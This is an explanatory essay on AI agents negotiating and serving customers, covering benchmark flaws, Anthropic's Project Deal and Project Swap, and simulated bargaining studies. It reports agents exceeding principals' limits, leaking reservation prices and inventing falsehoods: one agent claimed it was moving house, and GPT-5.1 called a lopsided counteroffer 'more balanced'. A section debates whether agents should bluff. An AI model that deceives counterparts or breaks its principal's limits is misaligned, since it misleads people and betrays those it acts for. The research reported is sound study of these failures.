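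The simulated customer is also a language model and makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read conversations and found customer errors in 47% of those in the airline domain, 40% in retail and 16% in telecom. Most errors did no harm, but in 13% of the airline conversations they made the task impossible to complete, so even a perfect agent would have scored only about 87%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in telecom to the customer's tools, because a customer who can check a simulated phone has less to make up.

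OpenRouter reports that its simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation before the agent has finished, or reveals its secret instructions. It also found that scores shift when a different model plays the customer. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 as the customer, with added instructions to avoid known mistakes, while OpenRouter uses Gemini 2.5 Flash. This difference alone could explain a gap of several points between two published scores for the same agent.

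Yao and colleagues argue that flawed simulated customers are partly realistic, since real people also misremember things and don't know the rules. This argument is fair for customers who are confused, but less so for one who reads out a hidden script. Some of the telecom customers are anxious and know little about phones, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional behaviour in ten domains. But each Tau-bench customer is new to the agent and has a request with exactly one correct outcome, so the tests leave out haggling, in which many prices may be acceptable, and customers who return with a trick that worked last time.

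The answer keys have caused as much trouble as the customers. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answers or contradictions in the policy. Even a correct key can produce a wrong grade. In an example from OpenRouter, an agent tells a customer they saved "$23,552.50" and fails because the software searches for "23553". Conversely, on tasks where the agent should refuse, it passes as long as it changes nothing, even if it refuses every customer for no reason.

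A more serious gap is that the test checks what the agent says only for required phrases. If a customer asks about a refund rule and the agent invents one, the database stays the same, and the agent passes as long as its reply includes any phrase the task requires. Air Canada's chatbot could have passed a test like this with the answer that cost the airline $812.02. A firm that uses database scoring also needs a person or another model to check whether the agent's statements are true.

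The developers have repaired many of the tasks. Sierra's 2026 version includes corrections from Anthropic and from an audit by Amazon, and Princeton now bases its main results on a cleaned set of airline tasks. Princeton also removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*.

Because the tasks are public, models may also have been trained on them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 private office tasks that includes customer support. Agents can get partial credit on a task, but they score zero if they break any of its guardrails. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 68.5%, but it fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks without breaking a guardrail.

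## Project Deal and Project Swap, where people sent agents to trade for them

Each Tau-bench task has one correct outcome, so software can mark the result right or wrong. A haggled price is harder to mark, because both sides can accept any price between their limits. One way to test how well agents bargain is to sell the same item several times with different agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with employees' belongings.

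### Four copies of one market

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers shaped their agent's system prompt. Each person had $100 to spend, and afterwards Anthropic gave them a gift card for $100 plus what they had earned, minus what they had spent.

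The market ran for a week in Slack, a workplace chat program. Software picked agents at random, and the chosen agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Agents could not consult the people they represented, even before committing to a purchase. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Opus 4.5 or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants could see one market of each kind in Slack, but did not know how they differed or which one would count. After the survey, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the all-Opus markets. Its agents had made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000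 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the participants met to hand over the goods.

### What the stronger model was worth

Anthropic compared the models using fixed effects, a statistical method that here compares each person with themselves, because Opus users or Haiku users might have happened to bring better things to sell. Someone who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other offered the same goods and gave the same instructions both times, so a difference in their results is evidence of the model's effect. Only people who switched models inform this estimate. Opus closed about two more deals per person than Haiku, a large effect given that the average participant took part in fewer than six deals per market, counting both purchases and sales.

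The same method can be used to compare prices across sales of the same item. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. If the models had been equally good, gaps at least this large would have occurred by chance about 3% of the time for selling and 1.5% for buying. The median price was only $12 and the mean was $20.05. Someone who made the average number of sales and purchases, just under three of each, would have been about $15 better off with Opus, without counting the extra deals.

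Some of this advantage may not come from haggling. Only completed sales have a price, and Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates could be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals. The bicycle's owner would benefit whether Opus haggled better or found a better deal. For a lab-grown ruby, the difference began with the asking price. Opus asked for $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer bargain it down to $35.

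Opus sellers got an average price of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of changing the buyer's model, but the two averages cover different items.

Much of the stronger model's gain also came at someone else's expense. When a seller gets $2.68 more, the buyer pays $2.68 more, and when an agent secures a snowboard, there is one fewer for the others. The experiment does not imply, then, that giving everyone Opus would produce two more deals per person. The real all-Opus market had slightly fewer deals than the other three markets, which averaged 199. Each participant would have had a reason to want the stronger model, even if the group gained little from everyone having it.

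Neither model bargained ruthlessly. Rowan, the employee who wanted the bicycle, had told the buying agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In an all-Opus market, that agent opened by saying it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent still asked for only $75 and settled for $65. A more determined seller would have asked for close to $100.

### Whether anyone noticed

In the survey, participants saw the results of all four markets and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and 1 and 7 meant unfair to one side or the other. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants were about 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals, also on a seven-point scale, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

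Participants also ranked their four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

The ranking is weak evidence for this. If people had no preference on average, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time. But 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. The split would need to be at least 20 to 8 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and even if two thirds of such people preferred their Opus results, a sample of 28 would fail that test more often than not. The fairness ratings support Anthropic's conclusion better, because they cover many individual deals and the averages are almost identical.

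People who preferred the Haiku result were not necessarily mistaken, either. The sets contained different things, and someone might reasonably overpay by $2 for a book they had wanted for months. More deals are also not always better. In the real market, the completed deals included one in which an agent bought an employee the exact snowboard the employee already owned.

Outside an experiment, the disadvantage would be even harder to notice. These participants could compare four results, but an ordinary seller would see only the $38 and would usually have no other sale of the same bicycle to compare it with. Anthropic needed four copies of a market and 782 sales to measure differences of about $2.50. A company that runs agents for thousands of people could make similar comparisons, but may not want to publish them if its cheaper agent does badly.

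Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, cites the finding as a reason to check what agents do rather than ask whether their users are happy. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,435 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Software checked whether each agent respected its principal's limits, asked permission when it had to, and kept private information private. In 48% of the agreements, the agent broke at least one of these duties, though the principal would have seen only that it had reached a deal. The rate ranged from 18% for the best model to 96% for the worst.

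These models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so stronger agents may do much better. Liu's simulated counterparty was also harsher than most agents are today. Once an agent revealed the worst price its principal would accept, the counterparty offered that price and refused to move. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain on average, but got nothing when it added one sentence revealing its limit. Rowan's agent made much the same mistake but lost little, because the seller's agent did not take advantage of it.

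### Asking for a tough negotiator

Participants gave their agents different instructions. One told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler" by colleagues. Claude read the interviews and identified who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

The agents could follow instructions about style, as Rowan's cowboy showed, but asking for a tough agent did not measurably improve the deals. Items from sellers who asked for one sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Asking for a tough agent also had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

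Instructions may still matter. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, and those who wanted a tough negotiator may have differed in ways beyond their asking prices. Telling an agent to be aggressive is also only one kind of instruction. In Liang and Xu's simulated supply negotiations, how patient each side was instructed to be had a large effect on the split. Anthropic also notes a tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how their agents performed.

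### How well an agent knows its principal

The agent got a duplicate snowboard because it didn't know that its principal already had one, not because it bargained badly. It had correctly worked out what kind of thing its principal liked. Agents sometimes made things up when they lacked information. One agent, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, explained a delay by saying that it had been busy moving into a new home. The dog's owner might reasonably have believed this. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

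Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published in September, directly measured how well agents understood what people wanted, which Project Deal had not done. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor to get everyone a summer read they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's own. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of the pairs of books.

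Ten books make 45 pairs. Ordering 61% of them correctly means getting 27 or 28 right, compared with an average of 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, since many pairs must have been books that the person liked about equally. But it is an unreliable basis for trading, because an agent that uses its ranking to choose between two randomly selected books from the ten will pick the one its principal likes less about four times in ten. Better bargaining does not correct a wrong ranking, and may make the agent more likely to get the wrong book.

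Anthropic found that the agents traded well. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. A firm that tested only how well the agents negotiated would have missed this problem.

The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's, because the researchers controlled the instructions as well as the models. Still, the result depends on which models and instructions they compared. Switching from a very weak model to a very strong one will affect outcomes more than switching between two similar prompts, and a prompt that tells an agent to accept any offer would presumably have a large effect.

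Telling the agent more, through a longer interview or access to past purchases, may not be enough to solve this problem. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which studies how information affects markets of AI agents, cautions that extra information can improve the opportunities agents identify without improving the outcomes they achieve. An agent that knows more about its principal can also reveal more. In Liu's tests, models revealed their principal's reservation price in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

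Agents could also ask before they buy, which Project Deal did not allow. A message saying "I've found you this snowboard for $40, shall I take it?" would have prevented the duplicate purchase, but the owner of the bicycle would not have learned from a similar message that $38 was a poor price. Approval works best when the principal knows something the agent doesn't, and principals usually don't know better than the agent whether a deal was well bargained.

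### Would weaker agents make society more unequal?

The Haiku users got worse terms because of a model they had not chosen and could not see. Anthropic asks whether such gaps could reinforce existing economic inequalities, but says its pilot was not designed to answer this question.

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made their agents, and they traded with colleagues using money they had just been given. These unusual conditions could bias the results in either direction. A weak agent might lose far more than a few dollars against a counterparty that pressed every advantage. But people pay more attention when they sell a car than when they sell a $12 item, so they might look up the going rate and spot a bad offer.

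The size of the gap is also uncertain. The experiment compared only two models from one company, and they were far apart in ability. People choosing between two leading agents would probably see a smaller difference. The $2.45 that Opus saved as a buyer is about 12% of the mean price. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller gap in simulated consumer sales, where buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more. The gap may have been larger in the experiment because used goods, such as a bicycle, have no standard price to guide either side.

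Project Deal also doesn't show who would end up with the weaker agents. Anthropic assigned them at random, so there is no reason to think that Haiku users were poorer. Weaker agents would widen existing gaps if poorer people tended to use them. Cost might not stop people from choosing a better model, because someone who saves $2.45 on a purchase could afford to pay a little more for the agent. But people will pay for a better agent only if they know it is better. If customers can't tell that their free agent bargains badly, its operator can keep using a cheap model without losing them. The survey results are therefore as important as the prices, which is a good reason to repeat the survey with more people.

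The gap between companies and their customers may matter more than the gap between one shopper and another. A retailer that makes thousands of similar deals can measure which model earns it more money, while a customer who buys one sofa cannot. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that corporate agents could also spread manipulative sales practices, such as scarcity cues and hidden information, faster and more widely than any human sales team. But it also describes how widely available consumer agents could counter these practices by comparing prices, flagging deceptive offers and negotiating for their users.

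Project Deal showed a hint of this levelling effect. After accounting for asking prices, people who wanted a gentle negotiator did not get significantly worse prices than people who wanted a tough one. Someone who hates haggling would often do worse in person and might gain the most from using an agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling than the kinds people already face. It argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users.

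The same paper discusses two proposed remedies: a baseline agent for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It says a solution probably won't come easily. A baseline agent would help people who would otherwise have a poor one or none, but companies could still buy something better. Matching agents by ability would have protected the Haiku users in Project Deal, who had plenty of other people to trade with. It would do less for a tenant whose landlord has the stronger agent, because the tenant can't negotiate the rent with anyone else.

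In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among agents. Some auctions make haggling skill irrelevant. If bids are secret and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, for example, a buyer's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. A weak agent can follow that rule as well as a strong one, but it has to know what the item is worth to its principal. After a five-minute chat, the agents in Project Swap often misjudged which of two books their principal preferred.

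## Thousands of simulated negotiations between models

Project Deal was large enough to detect small price gaps between models, but too small to measure how often agents make rare and expensive mistakes. Simulations can measure this because researchers can run thousands of negotiations with language models playing both buyer and seller. Researchers also set each side's reservation price, so they know exactly when an agent breaks a limit and which side gets the surplus. The drawback is that simulations don't involve real goods or real money.

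### Haggling over phones, cars and houses

Zhu and colleagues ran such a test in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They collected the retail prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. They then ran every pairing of nine models on 50 of these products at five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. They told both agents the retail price, but told only the seller's agent the cost and only the buyer's agent the budget. The highest budget was 20% above the retail price. The lowest was 20% below the seller's cost, so no price could satisfy both sides and a good agent would refuse to make a deal.

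The prompts told both agents to reject any deal that broke their limit, but some accepted anyway. Buyers' agents went over budget at rates from 0.4% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.8% (Qwen2.5-7B), and sellers' agents sold below cost at rates from 0.3% (o4-mini) to 7.9% (Qwen2.5-7B). Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000. The agent bought it for $900, which was below the usual price but $400 over budget. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the losses would fall on the buyers least able to afford them.

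A spending cap in the payment software would have blocked the over-budget purchases, but it would not have stopped agents from paying more than the retail price while staying within budget, as four of the weaker models sometimes did. This often began when the seller's agent asked what the buyer could spend. The prompt told the buyer's agent not to reveal its budget unless necessary, but many agents revealed it as soon as they were asked. If a phone retails for $1,000 and the agent admits to having $1,200, the seller can ask for $1,150. Some agents accepted such prices without objecting.

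Agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price within budget, although they were instructed to get the lowest price they could. The average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budgets. Part of this gap arises because tight budgets force larger discounts. An agent with $800 to spend on a $1,000 phone, for example, can buy it only at 20% off or more. But a shopper who gives an agent a high limit "just in case" may still pay more as a result.

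The last failure was deadlock, which Zhu and colleagues counted when two agents reached 30 rounds without agreeing or walking away. Typically, the seller's agent had stated its lowest price and the buyer's agent kept asking for less. Deadlocks were most common when the buyer's agent was a weaker model with a low budget, especially Qwen2.5-7B.

### Which failures newer models still make

Loss-making deals have become much rarer. Liang and Xu simulated a seller who makes goods for $30 each and a buyer who resells them for $60. The two agents negotiated a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer's agent knew whether demand would be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). When models bargained with copies of themselves, nearly all the loss-making deals came from two weakest-tier models that do not reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini made such deals in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B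 in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but does reason. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made only three loss-making deals in 1,440 negotiations with each other, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller.

Buyers' agents made more of these errors than sellers' agents. The seller's agent can check that it will not lose money just by multiplying the quantity by $30, whereas the buyer's agent has to estimate how many units it will sell.

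Some newer models still make mistakes on easier problems. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan and colleagues had models bargain over a single item, and Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 8.9% of the negotiations in which it knew only its own reservation price. That price is enough to identify a loss-making deal, so missing information does not explain the error. Software could catch such errors by comparing the agreed price with the reservation price before the deal becomes binding.

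Endless haggling has also become less of a problem, since 98.9% of Liang and Xu's negotiations ended in agreement within ten rounds. However, *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found that in 13,223 bargaining sessions between AI buyers and suppliers, the agents that captured the most surplus per deal sometimes held out until the talks collapsed. That risk may be reasonable for a firm with other suppliers, but not for one that needs a part urgently.

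Agents differ in how quickly they concede. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer and captured only 24.3% of the surplus in the deals it closed. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and captured 72.6%, but it closed 91.7% of its negotiations, the lowest share of any seller.

Some models newer than those Zhu and colleagues tested still reveal the budget. The cowboy agent in Project Deal, for example, announced its $100 budget. There is less evidence on whether newer agents would pay above the retail price, because Liang and Xu's contracts and the single-item bargains have no public list price.

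Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested for another weakness, anchoring, where the first number mentioned pulls the final price towards it. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times, and the opening offer closely predicted the final price. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that opening offers and final prices ranked in exactly the same order. Sellers' agents also favoured round opening prices such as 50, whatever the item had cost the seller.

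These correlations may exaggerate the effect. Ríos and colleagues expressed the opening offer and the final price as positions between the two reservation prices, which changed from game to game. If a seller always opened at 50 and settled at 45, the two positions would still rise and fall together, even though the opening offer had no influence on the final price. A better test would assign opening offers at random and measure whether final prices change with them.

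### Who got the larger share

In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, but changing the seller's model shifted it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. Compared with deals in which the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, weak sellers received 9.5% less on average, while weak buyers paid about 2% more.

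Part of this asymmetry comes from the baseline, in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself and settled only 6.1% below the retail price. A weak buyer's agent could lose no more than that discount unless it paid above retail, but a weak seller's agent could give away its whole margin. The average payment in this comparison was $1.4 million, so the percentages reflect house sales far more than phone sales.

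Ríos and colleagues found that a model good at buying or selling was not necessarily good at both. They gave the seller a reservation price of 40 and the buyer one of 60, and had six models play both roles against every opponent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dominated a version of the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if they never agree.

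In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the developer mattered as much as the model's general ability. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the surplus when buying from GPT-5-mini, which got only 35% when the roles were reversed. Across developers, ability did not reliably predict results. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, got only 27% of the surplus when selling to OpenAI's and Google's best models, but 61% when buying from Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

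The buyer's side had the advantage in these matches between developers, whereas the seller's model mattered more in Zhu and colleagues' work, possibly because Liang and Xu gave the private information about demand to the buyer, while Zhu and colleagues gave the private information about cost to the seller. So neither role is better in general, and a firm would have to test its agent in the role and kind of deal it will handle.

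Patience still had the largest effect on the split, but agents responded to it less than theory predicts. When the prompts described an impatient buyer and a patient seller, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. With the roles reversed, the buyer got 71% instead of about 91%. Each agent could also see how patient the other side was. A real supplier's agent cannot read the buyer's prompt, so a firm that tells its agent to be patient may gain less than these figures suggest.

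Firms can also train an agent to bargain. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a mid-sized model, with 30 billion parameters, that learned from the profit it made in practice negotiations. It captured more than twice as much surplus as far larger models, including GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to high. A retailer with thousands of past negotiations to learn from can train a similar specialist, so choosing a famous model may not protect a shopper, even if that model excels at mathematics.

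Yale University announced another comparison in December 2026, based on 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement did not name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). *PieArena* (2026), an earlier paper from researchers at Yale and elsewhere, tested agents on business-school negotiation cases and found that frontier models performed at the level of MBA students.

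### Walmart's suppliers

Pactum makes the agents that settle Walmart's small supplier contracts. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) notes that companies still have to decide how much authority to give such software.

Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that surround agents in real procurement to measure the model alone, so the simulated failure rates are not estimates for a system like this one. Those safeguards should catch a contract that plainly loses money, but they are less likely to catch a price that is slightly too high. If an agent overpays by 1% on 5,000 contracts worth $20,000 each, the firm loses $1 million, but someone reviewing a single contract would see a difference of only $200.

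Suppliers face the opposite risk. Stanford HAI warns that those without ample resources could lose millions as large companies automate these talks, and in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, weak sellers lost the most. But a supplier that has learned when the buyer's agent gives in can use that knowledge when it renews its contract the following year. These simulations don't capture this because the agents start every negotiation without a history.

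### When more information prevents a deal

Erdogan and colleagues tested whether agents trade better when they know each other's reservation prices, which would let them see at once whether a deal was possible. They used double auctions, where buyers and sellers name their prices at the same time. Each market had three buyers and three sellers of a single item, and each agent named one price and could not revise it. Software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

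In one version, each agent knew its own reservation price and how the buyers and the sellers ranked by reservation price. In another, agents knew everyone's exact reservation price. Full disclosure cut the gains from trade from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum when Claude Opus 5.5 played every role, and from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7. The drop was smaller for GPT-5.1, from 98.9% to 91.0%. The auctions still matched buyers and sellers so well that these models would have captured more than 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded.

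The trades failed because the agents became greedier. For example, the lamp's seller would accept $40 and its buyer would pay $70. If neither knows the other's limit, each risks losing the trade by pushing too hard, so the seller might ask for $48 and the buyer might bid $60, and they trade at $54. If both know both limits, the seller might ask for $62, knowing the buyer would pay $70, and the buyer might bid $48, knowing the seller would accept $40. The bid is then below the asking price, so there is no sale and the $30 surplus is lost. Any price from $40 to $70 would have worked if both had named it, but they can't work out which one to name from the limits alone.

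Disclosure did more harm when trades had a larger surplus. In markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a large surplus, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades under full disclosure. Where that surplus was small, several models completed more, probably because exact figures help an agent find a price in the narrow range both sides would accept.

Agents that could take turns making offers often agreed more under full disclosure, but on lopsided terms. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93%, while its deals became much less equal. Moving first was a large advantage when there was time for only one offer and one reply. A GPT-5.1 seller that knew the buyer's limit took 97.3% of the surplus when it moved first and 0.4% when the buyer did. With six messages, these shares were 74.5% and 32.6%, because the side that moved second could refuse and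 make a counteroffer.

Disclosure did help when good trades were hard to find. When agents could swap ten kinds of goods, disclosing exact values improved proposals for all ten models and increased total gains for nine. A marketplace might therefore share what each side cares about in a complicated deal but keep reservation prices private in a simple one.

### Warmth and dominance

An agent's manner also affects its results. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then met in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents, which were friendly, thanked the other side and asked questions, did better on all the main measures. MIT Sloan reports that many entrants had assumed a ruthless agent would do best. Dominant agents were good at claiming a large share of the value in the deals they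 made, but hard bargaining also led more talks to end without a deal.

Suppose a dominant agent takes 70% of the $30 surplus on the lamp but closes only 70% of its negotiations. It earns an average of $14.70 per negotiation. A warm agent that takes 60% and closes 90% earns $16.20. The dominant agent earns more per completed deal, so a firm that reviewed only completed deals would choose it even though it earns less overall.

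The entrants chose their own prompts, so the people who made their agents warm may also have been better at writing prompts. The result still fits with Project Deal, where asking for a tough negotiator brought no measurable benefit.

### Should an agent bluff?

A buyer who would pay $70 for a lamp might well say "I can't go above $50". People disagree about whether an AI agent should be willing to say the same.

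The argument for allowing agents to bluff about their limits is that people lawfully bargain this way and expect others to. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under a comment on the rules, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as such facts. On this view, a bluff about one's own limit deceives nobody who knows the custom, and an agent that refuses to bluff puts its principal at a disadvantage against everyone who does.

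Models sometimes bluff without being told to. In Liang and Xu's simulations, buyers with high demand had a reason to pretend that business was slow, because the seller would then expect less money. By an automated count, they did this in 13.8% of their turns on average, compared with 1.3% for buyers whose demand really was low.

Custom does not excuse every falsehood in a negotiation. An invented rival offer is a false statement of fact, and a person who makes one can be liable for misrepresentation. A firm that lets its agent bluff would need it to avoid such statements in thousands of conversations that nobody reads, which may be hard. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 described a counteroffer as "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a fairer deal, but a tired shopper might not have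 checked the numbers.

Those who want agents never to mislead can also argue that honesty has long-term benefits. If counterparties learn that a model's "final offer" is usually a bluff, they will ignore it even when it is true, and they will learn this quickly if thousands of firms use the model. An agent known to be honest could say "I can't go below $45" and save both sides several rounds of haggling.

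Honesty does not require an agent to reveal its limit. Liu's rule-based agent did well by keeping its limit to itself. An agent can decline to answer, but it has to do so consistently. If it says "no" when $65 is too much and "I'd rather not say" when it isn't, the seller will soon work out what the second answer means.

The case against bluffing seems much stronger for agents that sell to consumers. A shopper who asks a store's chatbot whether this is the lowest price may not realise that they are negotiating, and the German ruling against Aesthetify treated a chatbot's false answers as the company's own misleading conduct. A bluff about one's own limit does less harm between two firms that both know bluffing is customary. But none of these experiments compared an agent that bluffs with one that stays silent, so the evidence that would justify bluffing is missing.

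### A neutral AI for both sides

Haggling over price only divides the gains from a deal, but negotiating other terms can increase them. For example, a seller who doesn't care when a sale closes can offer a quick closing to a buyer who badly needs one, and both can benefit. Agents are not yet good at finding such trades. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deals with several terms, such as rent, lease length and utilities. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.3 out of 100 on a scale that heavily rewards deals with a large joint benefit.

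To find these trades, each side has to reveal what it wants, and the other could exploit that information. A buyer who admits to having a product launch next week may have to pay more. One solution is a neutral party that hears both sides in confidence. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an AI in this role with 344 people, who negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, the deal they reached was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

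Once the price is settled, the buyer can mention the launch without the seller using it to ask for more, because the original deal stands unless both sides agree to change it.

Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. GPT-4.1 left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added terms such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. People who had its help rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the others, and thought their deals were fairer. Older software for improving finished deals had far less success. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement reached a better deal. Users of that software had to reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote the new deal and people only had to accept or reject it.

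The experiment does not establish how much the new terms were worth. People may accept a harmless clause about payment dates because they have no reason to refuse it. Participants without the AI also had no interview after their negotiation, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed. A better comparison would interview everyone and score the deals against preferences the researchers set in advance.

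A simulation in *Who Should Know What?* supports the basic idea. When a mediator knew both sides' exact values and tried to maximise their total gain, outcomes were close to the best possible. However, agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with less information.

However, a neutral AI of this kind would not make up for a weak negotiator. It almost never changed the price, so a buyer who had overpaid by $1,000 would still have overpaid, although the terms would be clearer. The promise of confidentiality also protects people less if they will meet again. If the proposal says the sale must close within two days, the seller can guess that the buyer was in a hurry and may ask for more next time.

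## Magentic Marketplace and the manipulation of shopping agents

Most of the simulated negotiations began with a buyer and a seller already matched. A shopping agent also has to choose a seller, and sellers write much of what it reads while choosing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study the whole process, from search to payment.

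### A market run by agents

Each customer and business in this market has its own agent. The customer's agent searches a directory, messages businesses to ask about prices and services, and pays for one of the orders they propose. The customers and businesses are invented, and the businesses are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

One customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing. If flautas cost $11 on average, the right meal is worth $22, and an agent that buys it for $10 leaves the customer $12 better off. If the agent pays $9 at a restaurant without live music, the customer loses the whole $9. Bansal and colleagues added up these gains and losses and compared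 the total with the best possible one, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and read pages of results. Even then, the leading companies' models beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored everything else, so asking businesses questions was worthwhile. Some small models could barely shop. Qwen3-14B, for example, sometimes stopped before paying or bought far too much.

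### Long lists and first offers

The agents made worse purchases when they had more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first and accept it.

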